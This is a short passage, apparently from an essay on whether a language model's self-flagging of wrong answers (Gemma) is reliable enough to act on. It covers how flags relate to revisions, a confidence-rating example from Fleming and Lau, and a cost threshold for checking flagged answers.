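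The flags also have to affect what the model does next. Gemma's flags affected its revisions, or at least coincided with them: it changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27 percent of the wrong answers it had accepted. A model that can tell its wrong answers from its right ones may still fail this requirement. Fleming and Lau describe a person who rates every right answer as 90 percent likely to be correct and every wrong one as 80 percent. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a model that gave them and revised only answers it rated below 50 percent would never revise anything.

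Whether monitoring is good enough to rely on is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm an undetected error would do. If checking a flagged answer takes five minutes and an undetected error would waste an hour, checking is worthwhile when more than one flag in twelve falls on an error. Gemma's rates would meet that threshold even if it answered 98 percent of questions correctly, when one flag in four would fall on an error. If an error would waste only ten minutes, at least half of the flags would have to be correct, and Gemma's would not be worth checking at that accuracy. In either case Gemma still misses two errors in three, so how much to check an unflagged answer should depend on how important it is.
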